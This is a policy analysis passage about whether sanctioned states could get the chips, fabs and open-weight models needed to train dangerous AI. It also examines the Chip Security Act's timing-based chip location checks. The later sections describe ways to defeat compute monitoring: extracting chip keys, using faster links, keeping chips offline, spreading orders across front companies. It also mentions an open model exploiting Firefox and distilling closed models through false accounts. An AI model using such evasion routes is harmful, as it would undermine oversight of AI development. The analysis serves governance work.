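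Used machines make the case for sanctions weaker still. An older immersion machine can expose perhaps 150 wafers an hour. If it runs 60 percent of the time and each wafer has to pass through it 50 times, it can finish

150 × 720 hours × 0.6 ÷ 50 ≈ 1,300 wafers a month.

One second-hand lithography machine could thus in principle supply the small factory in the table, but the factory would also need dozens of other kinds of equipment for etching, coating, cleaning and inspection, and production would stop whenever its only lithography machine broke down. Even so, export controls would have to block nearly every lithography machine to prevent a small project, whereas they can keep China behind Nvidia even if many get through.

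AI may also shorten the work. Chip design is largely done in software, and current models are very good at software. Ahmad and Wagner note that Huawei and SMIC already had to develop their own design tools after losing access to American ones. Capable AI agents might let a smaller country do the same with far fewer people. To improve a fab's yield, however, engineers have to change a step, run wafers through the line and measure the results, which can take months. AI can help them choose better experiments and interpret the results, but it cannot make the wafers come out much sooner. It will probably save years on chip design, but fewer on the factory.

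### Whether a state could hide a fab

A large modern fab is hard to hide. It draws 100 megawatts or more and uses thousands of tonnes of water a day, much of it to make ultrapure water that leaves no trace on a wafer. It also needs huge clean rooms and regular deliveries of special gases and chemicals. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* finds no technical obstacle to monitoring for new fabs or to confirming a shutdown with satellite images and electricity data. It also suggests that rival states could easily verify a worldwide moratorium on new cutting-edge chips, because production is expensive and fragile and needs a lot of space.

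This argument is convincing for a factory like TSMC's but less so for a small one. A line for 1,000 wafers a month might need only 5 or 10 megawatts, and from above it could look like a pharmaceutical plant. Western intelligence agencies found Iran's mountain plant at Fordow before it began operating, but that is only one success, and nobody knows how many secret plants they have missed.

A small secret fab would probably be detected through its purchases and hiring before it was identified in overhead imagery. Japanese companies make most of the advanced photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used in every lithography step. It spoils within months, so a fab has to keep reordering it. A secret fab would also have to recruit hundreds of specialists. The lithography company Aishengna, for example, has no website and has disclosed nothing about its operations, but a report carried by Euronext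 used corporate and recruitment records to show that it shares an address with another lithography company.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends following chips through their supply chain instead of searching for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips. The same reasoning applies to the immersion lithography machines used to make chips. Few companies build them, and an agency that knew where each one was would not have to find every suspicious building. The paper also recommends interviews and whistleblower protection, which could help where satellite images show only a warehouse.

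Inspection inside a fab is less developed. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* says that inspecting fabs, for example to check that they make only authorised designs, would take significant effort to implement. Checking that new chips contain working monitoring hardware is further off and has no functional prototype. Inspectors can enter only where a government lets them in, so monitoring a state outside an agreement would have to rely mostly on satellites, trade records and informants.

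### China as a supplier

A rogue state could avoid all this by buying from China. For now, though, China has few chips to spare, as Sberbank has found. Central and local governments there help decide how much capacity each chip designer gets, according to Nikkei Asia. If Huawei expects buyers of its next chip to supply their own HBM, a Russian bank would have even more trouble than a Chinese one.

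American pressure also limits sales, but it deters some buyers more than others. In May 2025, the US Commerce Department warned that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world could violate its export rules. That is a serious risk for a company with business in the United States, but Sberbank is already under sanctions and has little to lose. China's chipmakers could lose the Japanese parts and foreign servicing that their machines still need, so the United States and its allies have some influence over Chinese exports. That influence will weaken as China replaces foreign suppliers.

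The shortage will eventually end. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030 in an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production. Supplying the equivalent of 10,000 H100s would take 1.1 percent of Huawei's output in 2026, but less than 0.1 percent of that 2030 output. China could then equip a friendly government without noticeably reducing the supply to its own companies, and smugglers could divert that many chips without Beijing's approval.

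Selling chip-making machines would be more dangerous than selling chips. China's toolmakers are growing quickly and will want foreign customers, so it has a commercial reason to sell the machines. But it also has a good reason to refuse, because a customer with its own fab may no longer need to buy replacement chips from China.

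## Downloadable models and cheaper training: how much computing power a late starter needs

A rogue state might get a few thousand AI chips from smugglers or a friendly supplier, but it could hardly get the hundreds of thousands that a leading company uses. What it could do with a few thousand depends on how fast the computing power needed for training falls and how much of the training it can skip by downloading existing models.

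### Training time on a small cluster

The length of a training run follows from a simple formula:

training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that chips reach in practice. An H100 peaks at about 989 trillion operations a second, so at the 40 percent utilisation assumed earlier, 1,000 H100s do about 3.96 × 10<sup>17</sup> useful operations a second.

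| H100s | Run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 months | 400 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 40 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 4 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 5 months |

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes banning training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and estimates that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train. One thousand H100s could do that much computation in four months. The larger run in the table is about 25 times the size of GPT-4's training run. The Indian drug company sent about 8,900 H100s to Russia, which would need four and a half years to complete the larger run, even if one owner had them all.

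These times are optimistic. A secret cluster with poor connections might reach only 20 percent utilisation, which would double each one. The formula also covers only the final training run, and developers use a lot of computing power on experiments before it. Epoch AI therefore separates research computing from final training runs when it compares OpenAI with two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai.

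### How fast the requirement falls

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computing power. Researchers call this algorithmic efficiency, although much of it comes from better training data. If efficiency tripled every year, a run would need 243 (3<sup>5</sup>) times less computing power after five years, and the 40-year run on 1,000 H100s would take about two months.

The tripling comes from Ho and colleagues, who studied language models from 2012 to 2023. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds the same rate with a different method. It tracks the price of reaching a given benchmark score with open models, removes the effect of cheaper hardware, and attributes the remaining 3× a year to better methods. But this measures savings in running models, which may differ from savings in training them. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* also cites a guess of about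 4× by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

Some newer estimates are much higher. A newsletter post from Epoch AI gives a best guess of 10× a year, with an 80 percent range from 2× to 50×. This estimate includes post-training, which turns a model that predicts text into one that can reason and carry out tasks. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds gains of 16× to 60× a year, based on the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached each level of ability with the least computing power. Its forecast for the following year is about 20×, with a range from 2× to 200×. This method relies on very few models per level, and Epoch AI notes that similar fits have produced rates as absurd as 30,000× a year.

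At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds gains of about 1.6× a year when the data and model size stay fixed. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports an in-between figure for one company's models, with K3 making about 2.5 times better use of computing power than K2, which came out a year earlier.

The table applies four of these rates to the run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. A state can often finish sooner by waiting for better methods before it starts, so the last two columns give the shortest total time, including the wait. At 3× a year, a state with 1,000 H100s would finish soonest by waiting 3.4 years and then training for 11 months.

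| Yearly gain | Source of the rate | Run on 1,000 H100s, started in five years | Shortest total time, 1,000 H100s | Shortest total time, 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | Gundlach | 3.8 years | 8.4 years | 3.5 years |
| 3× | Ho and colleagues; *The Price of Progress* | 2 months | 4.4 years | 2.3 years |
| 10× | Epoch AI | 3.5 hours | 2.4 years | 1.4 years |
| 20× | MIRI | 7 minutes | 1.9 years | 1.2 years |

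The seven-minute figure is not credible, because MIRI measured its rate over about two years in which the leaders were spending heavily and publishing some of what they learned, and that rate is unlikely to hold for five years. But the uncertainty about the rate matters a lot for policy, because 1,000 chips are a distant problem at 1.6× a year and a fairly urgent one at 10×.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

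Some of this progress may be out of reach for a small developer. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models of two kinds: the LSTM, a leading design for language models before 2017, and the transformer, which replaced it. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run, and the researchers calculate that at the scale of 2023, an LSTM would have needed 352 times as much computing power as even an early transformer.

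Most of the other improvements they tested helped about equally at every scale and together raised efficiency by less than 10×. They conclude that a small developer gained less than 100× in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, compared with the 22,000× that Ho and colleagues had estimated.

The small-scale experiments are sound, but the 352× figure is an extrapolation across about five orders of magnitude. The study also stops in 2023 and does not test better data, which may matter more than better designs. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined the published methods and data sets of each year from 2019 to 2025 in runs of up to 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP. Better data gave a gain of 12× and better models a gain of 3.7×. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 1.9× a year, which also suggests that progress is slow at small scale.

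For a late starter, inventing such a technique is much harder than copying it. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers in which a design called mixture of experts saves only about 10 percent in a run of 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP but makes a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP four times as efficient. A state that tried the design on a small cluster could easily discard it. Epoch AI similarly found that the largest past advances took a lot of computing power to develop and validate.

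But if a leading company has already proved the technique, the state can use it at full scale the first time. Even a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP is nearly 80 times the size of the 2023 runs in Gundlach and colleagues' calculation, so the state would get most of the benefit. Scale dependence therefore makes it hard for a poor state to discover techniques itself but does little to stop it from copying other people's.

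### What a state gets by downloading Kimi K3.1 Pro

A state can also skip most of the training by using an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The strongest such model is Kimi K3.1 Pro from Moonshot AI, a start-up in Beijing, which published the weights on 4 November 2026. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) describes them as available for independent deployment. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the model scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 58.2 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 66.4 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

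The model's 2.8 trillion parameters are only a modest obstacle. K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, whose weights are a 1.56-terabyte download (Willison 2026) that fits on one ordinary hard drive. Thunder Compute, a cloud company, estimates that running K3 takes about 1.4 terabytes of memory, which would fill 18 H100s before the model processed any text. It also reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for serving customers. Eight of the servers that went from India to Russia hold 64 H100s and would cost about $2.2 million at the price the Russian buyers paid. H100s would probably run the model more slowly than newer chips, however.

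A state that has the weights can also change the model by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on new material, such as military documents or examples of successful hacking. Adjusting every parameter takes much more memory than running the model. At a standard 16 bytes per parameter, it needs about 45 terabytes, the memory of 560 H100s. Methods that need less hardware freeze the original model and train a small add-on. Adjusting every parameter is hard even for professionals. *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3* (Feng and Bertoncini, 2026) describes how the authors' company, Applied Compute, had to rebuild parts of its training system to do it. But this was published a month after K3's weights came out, and the company now offers K3 fine-tuning to its customers.

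Distillation is training a smaller model on the answers of a larger one. In an early example cited by Epoch AI, DistilBERT kept 97 percent of the language model BERT's ability with 40 percent fewer parameters and 3 percent as much training computation. A state could distil K3.1 Pro into a model that fits on a single server. It could also distil a closed model by collecting its answers through false accounts until the provider noticed.

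The state would still lack the computing power to run the model at scale. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* says that Moonshot itself had to stop taking new subscribers because it was short of computing power. MIRI argues that a country with few chips could not run the best existing models at a competitive cost. That would seriously handicap a company selling AI services, but it would matter much less to an intelligence agency that needs a few hundred copies and does not care about profit. The handicap is also shrinking. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes this decline as faster than for any other transformative technology.

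### How far open models trail

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag from the release of the first public closed model with the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, because another 29 days had passed without a better open model. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at release, and Amazon's Ergo was 175.

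Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index of ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a lag of six to seven months in hacking. *How far behind are open models?* finds four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, even unintentionally, so the private figure is probably fairer. All these comparisons leave out models that companies have built but not released.

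Even ten months is short compared with the 40 years in the first table. A state that downloads K3.1 Pro gets a model about as good as the best public models from a few months to a year earlier, regardless of its own researchers' ability. It then has to make further progress without anyone to copy, and distillation will not help much because a student model rarely becomes much better than its teacher.

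Post-training is more worrying because it can add a lot to an existing model. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later model o3. The two predicted unseen text about equally well after their initial training, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a scale of ability and o3 scored 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeds. Moonshot likewise made K3.1 Pro from K3 in about three months, using much more post-training. The company has not said how much computing power this took, so it is hard to tell whether a state with a few thousand chips could improve an existing model in the same way.

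### Misusing a model and building a more dangerous one

Hacking with an existing model takes little computing power. In a controlled test described by Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 broke into six versions of the Firefox browser. It studied security patches that had not yet reached users and worked out how to attack the flaws they fixed. At about $1,000 per version, these attacks cost too little for chip controls to stop them.

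Developers can make misuse harder before they release a model. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 percent, still far above its predecessor's 33 percent. A government with its own hackers could put some of the missing material back by fine-tuning. The main defence against such misuse is that other countries have better models and can use them to find and fix security flaws first.

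Manheim's argument is about building a more dangerous system, which still requires a lot of computing power. Building a new system and using an existing one overlap as problems when the existing model is good at AI research, because a state can then use it to help build its successor.

### AI agents and the shortage of experts

Manheim's second premise treats a lack of expertise as a separate barrier. Part of that barrier has gone because developers publish so much. Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, reports that Moonshot released K3 with a detailed technical report and three of its core training tools. Developers disclose less about their training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found none with a full data recipe. But a newcomer can get a long way with public data. *Motif 3* (2026),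 the technical report on a smaller developer's model, states that the model's 12.5 trillion tokens (word fragments) of training text include all the released parts of Nvidia's Nemotron collection.

AI can increasingly do the skilled work too. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested public models for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI. The best models now succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Mozilla puts open models about 4.4 months behind on tasks of this kind, so a downloadable model might manage tasks of about 12 hours. In one of Moonshot's own tests, K3.1 Pro did the kind of work that junior researchers do. It built a simulation of human walking, analysed failed experiments and improved the controller until the figure walked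 for 11 seconds instead of collapsing.

Capable AI agents would help North Korea more than Russia, which already has competent developers. But agents have to test the training methods they propose, and the tests use the same scarce chips as the agents themselves and the final training run. A state with 1,000 H100s could soon have more ideas than it could try. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR estimates Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, and attributes perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up to AI. Anthropic has an enormous amount of computing power for its agents to use, so a state with few chips should expect a much smaller gain. AI agents would therefore considerably reduce a state's need for its own experts, but make its supply of chips more important.

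### A moving frontier and a halted one

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) concludes that chips are no longer a permanent chokepoint, because algorithms have improved and chips are being smuggled. It cites DeepSeek, which built very competitive models under export controls. But better algorithms let every developer do more with its chips, so a company with a hundred times as many chips also benefits, and it benefits more than a smaller developer if the algorithms work best at large scale.

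The leading companies are also advancing. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines OpenAI's figures on how well 13 of its models predict unseen code. Since early 2026, the models' errors have fallen about seven times faster than from 2022 to 2025. Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A state that cannot add chips will fall further behind both companies, even if it copies every published method.

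This reply works if the danger comes from being overtaken, but not under a moratorium, when the leading developers would stop advancing. MIRI's estimate that a state with little computing power would need many years then depends on how fast methods improve outside the agreement. They would probably improve more slowly than they do now, because the state could copy only the models that existed when the halt began and would have too few chips to find the techniques that work only at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues expect that limits on computing power could slow algorithmic progress substantially.

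A rate near 1.6× a year is therefore more plausible for an isolated state than 10×. With 1,000 H100s, the state would need more than eight years for the run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, so MIRI's "many years" is reasonable. With 10,000 H100s, it would need three and a half years. Nobody knows whether a run of that size would produce a dangerous system. If only a run ten times larger would be dangerous, a state with 10,000 H100s would need more than eight years, though starting from a good downloaded model could shorten that.

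## The Chip Security Act: finding out where AI chips have gone

Ten thousand AI chips would be a lot for Iran, North Korea or Russia, but smugglers have probably taken far more into China. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced chips to China since 2022. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with a CSET researcher, cites an estimate that smugglers brought over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That is enough for one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. The Chip Security Act, a US bill, would help the government find out where exported chips end up, which would be a first step towards the monitoring in Manheim's third premise.

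### Counting smuggled chips

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly. Jacob Feldgoise, the CSET researcher in the interview, explains that indictments and journalists have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, which together give a minimum. Epoch AI and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, have built statistical models to estimate the total, including undetected smuggling. The result depends heavily on how much smuggling stays hidden. The true total is twice the known one if 50 percent is hidden, and ten times the known one if 90 percent is. CNAS's estimate for 2024 ranged from 10,000 chips to several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000. The figure of 450,000 for two years could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

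C4ADS made a more cautious count in September 2026, including only chips it could find in documents. Between July 2025 and January 2026, Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. C4ADS also found 50 shipments, worth $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. At the universities' price, that would be about 440 chips. Together, these purchases and shipments account for roughly a thousandth of the 450,000. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade, and the criminal cases suggest it is right.

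In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. A March 2026 letter from the office of Senator Tom Cotton, the Arkansas Republican who sponsored the Chip Security Act in the Senate, cites the arrest of employees of the server maker Super Micro over alleged sales to China. A headline in Wccftech's *The U.S. Is Reportedly Adding Location Tracking Mechanisms to AI Server Shipments* (2025) puts the alleged smuggling at $2.5 billion. At the price the Russian buyers paid for their servers, that sum would buy about 74,000 chips, a sixth of the two-year estimate.

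The largest company under suspicion is Megaspeed, a Singapore firm that imported $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025. A federal indictment alleges that it helped divert AI technology to China, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing. Nobody has published how much of the $4.6 billion worth of hardware, if any, went on to China.

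Most of these cases involve middlemen, any of whom can divert a chip from its declared buyer. Because most of the chips are made abroad, they often never enter the United States, where customs officers could stop them. Nvidia long played down the problem. In May 2025, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of any diversion and noted that one of the company's systems weighs nearly two tonnes. On 3 December 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that smuggling was happening and blamed leaks along a "complicated and vast" supply chain. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) quotes both statements.

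The 450,000 chips are a useful addition to China's large domestic supply, but a tiny part of that flow would be enough for a rogue state to run a serious project. One percent is 4,500 chips. If they were H100s in one well-connected cluster, they could complete a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, in less than a week, and a run the size of GPT-4's in about four months. A run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would still take them nearly nine years. These 4,500 H100s would be 0.03 percent of the computing capacity that chip companies had sold by the end of 2025, so a monitoring system could keep track of 99.9 percent of the world's AI chips and still lose three times as many.

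### How a chip can show where it is

The method that most proposals favour works by timing a chip's replies:

1. The manufacturer stores a secret key in the chip and keeps a matching public key. The public key can check the chip's signatures but cannot forge them.
2. A landmark server, meaning a trusted computer at a known location, sends the chip a random number and starts a timer.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it straight back.
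4. The server stops the timer, checks the signature and calculates how far away the chip could possibly be.

The number has to be new each time, or the owner could record an old reply and replay it from somewhere else. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, and it has to travel both ways. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most

200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

from the server. In practice it is probably much closer, because cables take detours and the equipment along the way adds delay.

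Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives the example of a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. Suppose the landmark server is in Kuala Lumpur. The nearest part of China, the island of Hainan, is about 1,900 km away. A reply from there through fibre would take at least 19 milliseconds, so a reply in 10 milliseconds would rule out China. The owner can easily make a chip look farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make it look closer than it is, because the signal can't travel faster than physics allows.

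A slow reply is harder to interpret, because a chip that takes 30 milliseconds to respond may be in Shenzhen or in Malaysia on a congested network. A failed check is therefore a reason to investigate. Using several landmark servers in different places can narrow down where the chip might be.

Because of geography, this works less well for Iran, North Korea and Russia than for China. The table assumes a landmark server in the same city as the chip, and its distances are approximate.

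| Where the chip should be | Where it must not be | Distance | Slowest reply that rules this out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuala Lumpur | China | 1,900 km | 19 ms |
| Astana, Kazakhstan | Russia | 300 km | 3 ms |
| Dubai | Iran | 150 km | 1.5 ms |
| Dandong, China | North Korea | 1 km | 0.01 ms |

Three milliseconds is achievable with a server nearby and a good connection. At 1.5 milliseconds, the time the chip needs to sign its reply starts to matter. The last row cannot be achieved, because Dandong is just across a river from the North Korean city of Sinuiju. But most chips that end up in Russia or Iran will be farther than that from where they should be. A chip sold to a company in Mumbai but installed in Moscow, about 5,000 km away, could not answer a server in Mumbai in less than 50 milliseconds.

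### Accuracy, cost and ways to cheat

Satellite navigation is far more precise than timing methods, but AI Frontiers notes that its signals often cannot get through the walls of a data centre. They are also easy to fake. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, estimates that faking GPS costs about $200. It puts the accuracy of timing methods at 10 to 1,000 km, which is usually enough to tell one country from another.

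IAPS estimated that a software version would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, and would probably need no new hardware. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026) calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". It describes a larger system, in which one organisation would have to know where every chip should be, even after the chip changes hands several times, and inspectors would follow up suspicious cases. CSET wants an independent company to run the servers, because a chip company that ran them itself would have to report its own customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls, would certify the independent company.

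CSET compared the timing method with physical inspections, video inspections, sending chips in by mail, inventory software and other ways of locating a chip electronically. It asked whether each method was accurate, repeatable and secure against cheating, and whether its results could be checked. Only the timing method and physical inspections passed. CSET then simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different assumptions, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than the timing method. This strongly supports timing as a cheap first check, but CSET also warns that the method has serious shortcomings that had received too little attention.

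Location verification only works on a chip that is switched on and connected. Avellar points out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) that it reveals little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, which is when middlemen have them. US authorities have tried to cover this stage by hiding trackers in some server shipments, according to SiliconANGLE's *US government placing trackers in AI server shipments* (2025), which cites Reuters. Wccftech reported that resellers in China had removed many of them.

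A second weakness is that someone with physical access to a chip might extract its secret key, as Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*. A computer in Malaysia could then answer for a chip in Russia. Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by tiny differences in the hardware instead, which are much harder to copy than a key. Their prototype recognised chips with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small tests, and nobody has shown that it works across millions of chips that age and run at different temperatures.

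Someone could also defeat the timing check by using a faster connection. Wireless radio and laser links carry signals at about 300 km per millisecond, so a 10-millisecond reply could come from a chip up to 1,500 km away. IAPS raises a similar problem with dark fibre, which is private cable that avoids the congestion and detours of the public internet. A system that assumes ordinary internet delays would underestimate how far away such a chip might be. The safe solution is to assume that signals travel at the speed of light, but this makes the search area larger and is least useful near a border.

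IAPS thinks that combining timing with a central register of chips would make large-scale cheating impractical for most adversaries other than nation states. That exception includes Iran, North Korea and Russia. The method should stop an ordinary smuggler much more reliably than it stops an intelligence agency with a good laboratory.

### Knowing where a chip is and what it computes

A location check would confirm a chip's approximate region without showing what models the chip trains or what data it processes. The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, makes this point in reply to people who call the technology spyware. It is a good answer on privacy, but it also means the check is of limited use for halting dangerous AI, because the same servers in the same building could be serving a hospital or training a model that a treaty forbids.

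Avellar separates three things an enforcement agency might want to verify: where the chips are, who has them and what they are used for. To check use, Avellar suggests that in the near term the agency compare a customer's stated purpose with company records. That could expose a furniture importer who claims to need 2,000 AI chips for research, but it would not show what happens on the chips afterwards. IAPS mentions that a location system might reveal a large cluster in one region, which would hint at a big training run and roughly indicate its size. The owner could prevent this by keeping the chips offline.

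Besides reporting their location, chips could limit how they are used. IAPS describes locking a chip that cannot confirm its location, much as printers reject ink cartridges from another region, or slowing the connections between chips to make them much less useful for training. Either measure would affect a rogue state more than a location check alone, because a missing chip would lose much of its value. But a lock needs far better protection against tampering, because anyone who breaks it can use the chip indefinitely, whereas a fake location reply only hides the chip until an inspector visits.

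### From May 2025 to the defence bill

Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, it covered advanced chips that already needed an export licence and would have required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and former particle physicist who has designed chips, was then planning his own House bill. He wanted regulators to track chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting up. Foster told Reuters that much of the tracking technology was already built into Nvidia's chips, and independent experts agreed. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* adds that Google's parent, Alphabet, reportedly uses something similar to track its own AI chips.

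Foster later co-sponsored the Chip Security Act, which does not contain his lock. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. That version lets the Commerce Department choose from several security mechanisms, and its choice need only include one. The options include timing checks, but also periodic audits at the buyer's site. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares this version with the original.

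| Requirement | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| A basic security mechanism for exported chips | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Reports when a check fails or someone tampers with a chip | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| An assessment of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| Stronger mechanisms, if the assessment favours them | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them, within two more years |

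If Congress passed these deadlines in December 2026, basic checks would be due by December 2027, and stronger ones might not arrive until the end of 2030. Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, thinks this is far too slow. Rehman also objects that "periodic" audits need not be surprise audits, so a smuggler could prepare for them, and that Commerce is allowed but not required to record where every exported chip is. These objections seem right, and the lack of a required record is the most serious. Without a list of where chips should be, an agency could find out that a chip is in Malaysia and still not know that it shouldn't be there.

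The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chip companies' trade group, opposed the bill the same month, calling its tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster says that when he went through the technical details with representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) takes this from an interview Foster gave to MIT Technology Review in November. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm the account.

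Both may be partly right. Measuring a reply time is easy, and companies already do it, but no one has tested a system that covers millions of chips in dozens of countries and resists deliberate cheating. CSET therefore recommends a trial period in which companies could try different methods before BIS decides which to require. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* goes further and argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale, partly because chips sit inside servers in complicated facilities. That would make it hard to find a particular rack in Singapore, but an agency doesn't need to find the rack to know whether the chip is in Singapore or Russia. Cotton's office concedes in its March letter that "no tool is foolproof".

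In June 2026, six companies that track international shipments of sensitive technology backed the bill, according to Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China*. They know the work well, but such a law might also bring them business. By July, lawmakers were trying to add the proposal to the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. China protested that the move threatened global supply chains, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

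The last obstacle was Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, who agreed on 3 December, shortly before Huang testified. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that a senior House Republican released the text of the defense bill on 8 December and that a vote could come the same week. The text includes the Chip Security Act, the MATCH Act on chip-making equipment, and a bill to stop sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. The defense bill was not yet law on 9 December.

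Nvidia may start some monitoring before the Act requires it. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company said it would require neoclouds (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for US government audits. Faisal also says that the Act would accept inventory monitoring in place of location tracking. CSET found that inventory software is not secure enough, because the customer controls the computers it runs on. If the Commerce Department accepts it anyway, the law could take effect on time and still be easy for a dishonest customer to evade.

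### What the Act would do against Iran, North Korea or Russia

The drug company in Mumbai that exported servers to Russia is a good test case because it spread its shipments over five months. With a working timing system and a register, every chip would have had a declared location in India. The first chips sent to Russia would soon have missed their checks or responded too slowly, and BIS could have asked the company where they were. An honest company could have shown the servers to an inspector, but this one had already exported them, and Dell could then have refused to supply the rest.

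The Act could therefore make it hard to use the same middleman for long. It would probably not stop the first batch from being smuggled, especially if the smuggler claimed for a few months that the servers were still in a warehouse. A state that wanted a steady supply would have to keep finding new front companies, but one that wanted 4,500 chips once could order them through several companies at about the same time and have them all before anyone had finished investigating the first. Nvidia's own rule for neoclouds would not have covered the Mumbai exporter, which was a pharmaceutical company.

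The system can do little once chips reach a hostile country, because the owner can disconnect them from the internet. American officials would know that the chips were missing and who had bought them, which is useful for a prosecution, but not which building they were in. BIS also cannot send inspectors to Moscow or Pyongyang. It is already struggling with the cases it has, and Avellar doubts that even the $450 million the Trump administration has requested for the bureau's next budget would fully solve this.

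North Korea has a further advantage if it buys its chips in China, as seems most likely. Those chips may have been smuggled once already, so they would already be missing from the monitoring system when North Korea bought them. Even a perfect check on chips entering China would reduce the supply there and raise the price, but it would not detect chips moving from China to North Korea.

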